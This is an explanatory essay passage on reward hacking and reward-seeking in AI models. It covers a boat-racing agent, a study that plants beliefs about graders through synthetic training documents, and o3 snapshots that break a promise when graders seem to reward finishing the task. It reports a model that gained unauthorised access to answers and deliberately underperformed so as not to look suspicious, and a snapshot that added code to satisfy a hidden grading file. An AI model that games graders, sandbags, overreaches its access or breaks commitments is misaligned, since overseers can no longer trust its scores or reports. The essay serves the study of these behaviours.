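In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* attributes this to the way the company specified the reward.

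A model that misreads the chef sentence and a boat that circles in a lagoon both do something their developers didn't want. More reasoning removed most of GPT-5's garden-path errors, whereas a more capable boat agent would circle more efficiently. A system uses added ability to pursue its goals, so a flaw that disappears with more ability was probably never a goal. Behaviour that keeps leading to the same outcome as conditions change, and improves with skill, is direct evidence of a goal.

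A model that appears to fail may be achieving its goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who saw only the score would have counted the shortfall as ordinary error.

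"Goal" may also be too strong a word for what the boat had. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends the term "cognitive patterns" for computations inside an AI that influence its actions and may become active only in certain situations. A pattern that makes the boat grab any rubbish in view influences its behaviour without being a desire for tidiness.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) makes a related distinction between reward hacking and reward-seeking. A system hacks its reward when it does something unintended that scores well. It seeks reward when it works out what would score well and acts on that. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it, since it had no concept of a reward. A model that could fake its way past a program's tests, but holds back because a grader might notice, seeks reward without hacking it. Because its behaviour is what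 the developers wanted, looking for errors would not reveal the motive.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find such a motive, researchers have to separate two things that normally go together. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, separated what a model's users or developers want from what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

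They wrote thousands of fake documents, including news articles, memos and training manuals, and trained two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer an explicit loop. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks that mention neither preference, and the researchers calculate:

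gap = rate of compact lists when the grader likes them and users don't − rate when users like them and the grader doesn't

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has −100, and one that ignores both has 0. (For most comparisons the researchers used log odds instead, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.)

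Several details of the design guard against other explanations. The training documents describe only what graders and users like, never how AI models behave, so a model can't simply imitate behaviour described in them. The researchers put the preferences in these documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They made the grader's preferences conflict with the users' because, in earlier trials, models that learned one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

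The researchers first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later snapshots favoured the grader more on average, though the trend varied from test to test. The results changed comparatively little between snapshots when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

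The results were more worrying in a test of honesty, where the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said graders reward finishing the task | Broke it when documents said graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about graders roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what graders rewarded. The late snapshot broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about honesty caused most of the change.

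In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Unlike errors on garden-path sentences, these results bear directly on a model's goals. The late snapshot could keep its promise, and mostly did when it believed that graders rewarded honesty. When only that belief changed, its behaviour changed too. However, the results cover unreleased snapshots on a narrow set of tasks, and something else in the documents may have favoured one side. Models also sometimes recognised the test. One chose what users wanted, reasoning that graders would reward that choice, which would make a reward-seeker look loyal to users.

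vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The study was one person's course project and may have missed a small effect, but it's a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

### Why the habit might spread

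A simple formula from evolutionary theory gives a first idea of why a habit becomes more common during training. If p is the share of attempts in which a model thinks about its grader, then:

growth of the habit ∝ p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the habit − average reward without it)

The habit spreads only if it earns more reward, and it spreads slowly while it is rare. With the same advantage in reward, it grows about 25 times as fast at a frequency of 50% as at 1%, so developers could overlook it for much of a training run.

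*Physics of RL*, a forum post, builds on this with a toy model in which practice on one task carries over to similar ones. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gets a hundredth of the practice. Asking "what will the grader check?" could help with all of them, so every task can reinforce it. In the toy model, a habit that starts out very rare can still become dominant if the training is varied enough. This result depends on generous assumptions, including that thinking about the grader improves performance on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter objected that if a model needs the ordinary skill for each task anyway, it gains little by also thinking about the grader. The o3 results don't test the idea, because they come from a single training run with no comparison run on less varied tasks.

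In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a testable framework. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they checked it against real training runs.

### Pleasing the examiner

Reward-seeking occurs in people too. Students ask what will be on the exam, and employees work towards the figure that decides their bonus. Meinke, who worked on both the o3 study and the framework, sometimes calls the trait "grader-sycophancy", a name that likens it to human flattery. One o3 snapshot added an irrelevant piece of code because a hidden grading file looked for it. A student who has seen the mark scheme might similarly add a key phrase to an answer.

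But students usually want a good grade for the sake of something else, such as a job or their parents' approval, and they still have friends and scruples after the exam. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, which would be stranger. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish these cases, because it counts a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval as an end or as a means.

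The difference would matter most when no grader is present. A person who crammed for an exam still has other reasons to behave well afterwards, while a pure reward-seeker might have none, or might imagine a grader and try to please it. Current models may fall somewhere in between. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that models follow automated graders to the letter but try harder to work out what people mean, which would partly confine the habit to automated settings.

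The persona view could be tested by checking which other traits appear as a model learns to seek reward. If the model is playing a familiar character, such as an ambitious student who cuts corners, it should pick up other traits of that character, just as models trained to write insecure code became malicious. If reward-seeking grows without those traits, training more likely built it from scratch. For now, the o3 results are good evidence of goals that developers didn't intend, which is enough to cause trouble, but weak evidence that a person couldn't have those goals.

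The table rates how useful each quirk is for judging whether models resemble people in their processing, reasoning or goals. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far, and several rely on evidence from models that are no longer current.

| Quirk | Processing | Reasoning | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading garden paths such as the chef sentence | Moderate, in favour of a resemblance | Weak | None |
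| Surprisal that fails to predict when readers go back | Weak, because it mainly tests a theory about people | None | None |
| Storing a sentence's content at its full stop | Strong, in some small models | Weak | None |
| Learning "A is B" but not "B is A" | Strong, in models from 2023 | Weak | None |
| Decoding likely messages better than unlikely ones | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" | Moderate, mostly about tokens | Weak | None |
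| Predicting people less well after post-training | Weak | Weak | None |
| Adding by one method and describing another | Strong | Strong, for arithmetic | Weak, by undercutting what models say about themselves |
| Keeping the same moral rating when the meaning changes | Moderate | Moderate | Weak, by undercutting humane verdicts |
| Drifting into odd language while reasoning | Weak | Moderate | Weak, by making goals harder to read |
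| Making threats or claiming a secret love of paperclips | None | None | Weak, because stories supply the words |
| Breaking a promise when graders seem to reward it | None | Weak | Strong for unintended goals, weak for alien ones |
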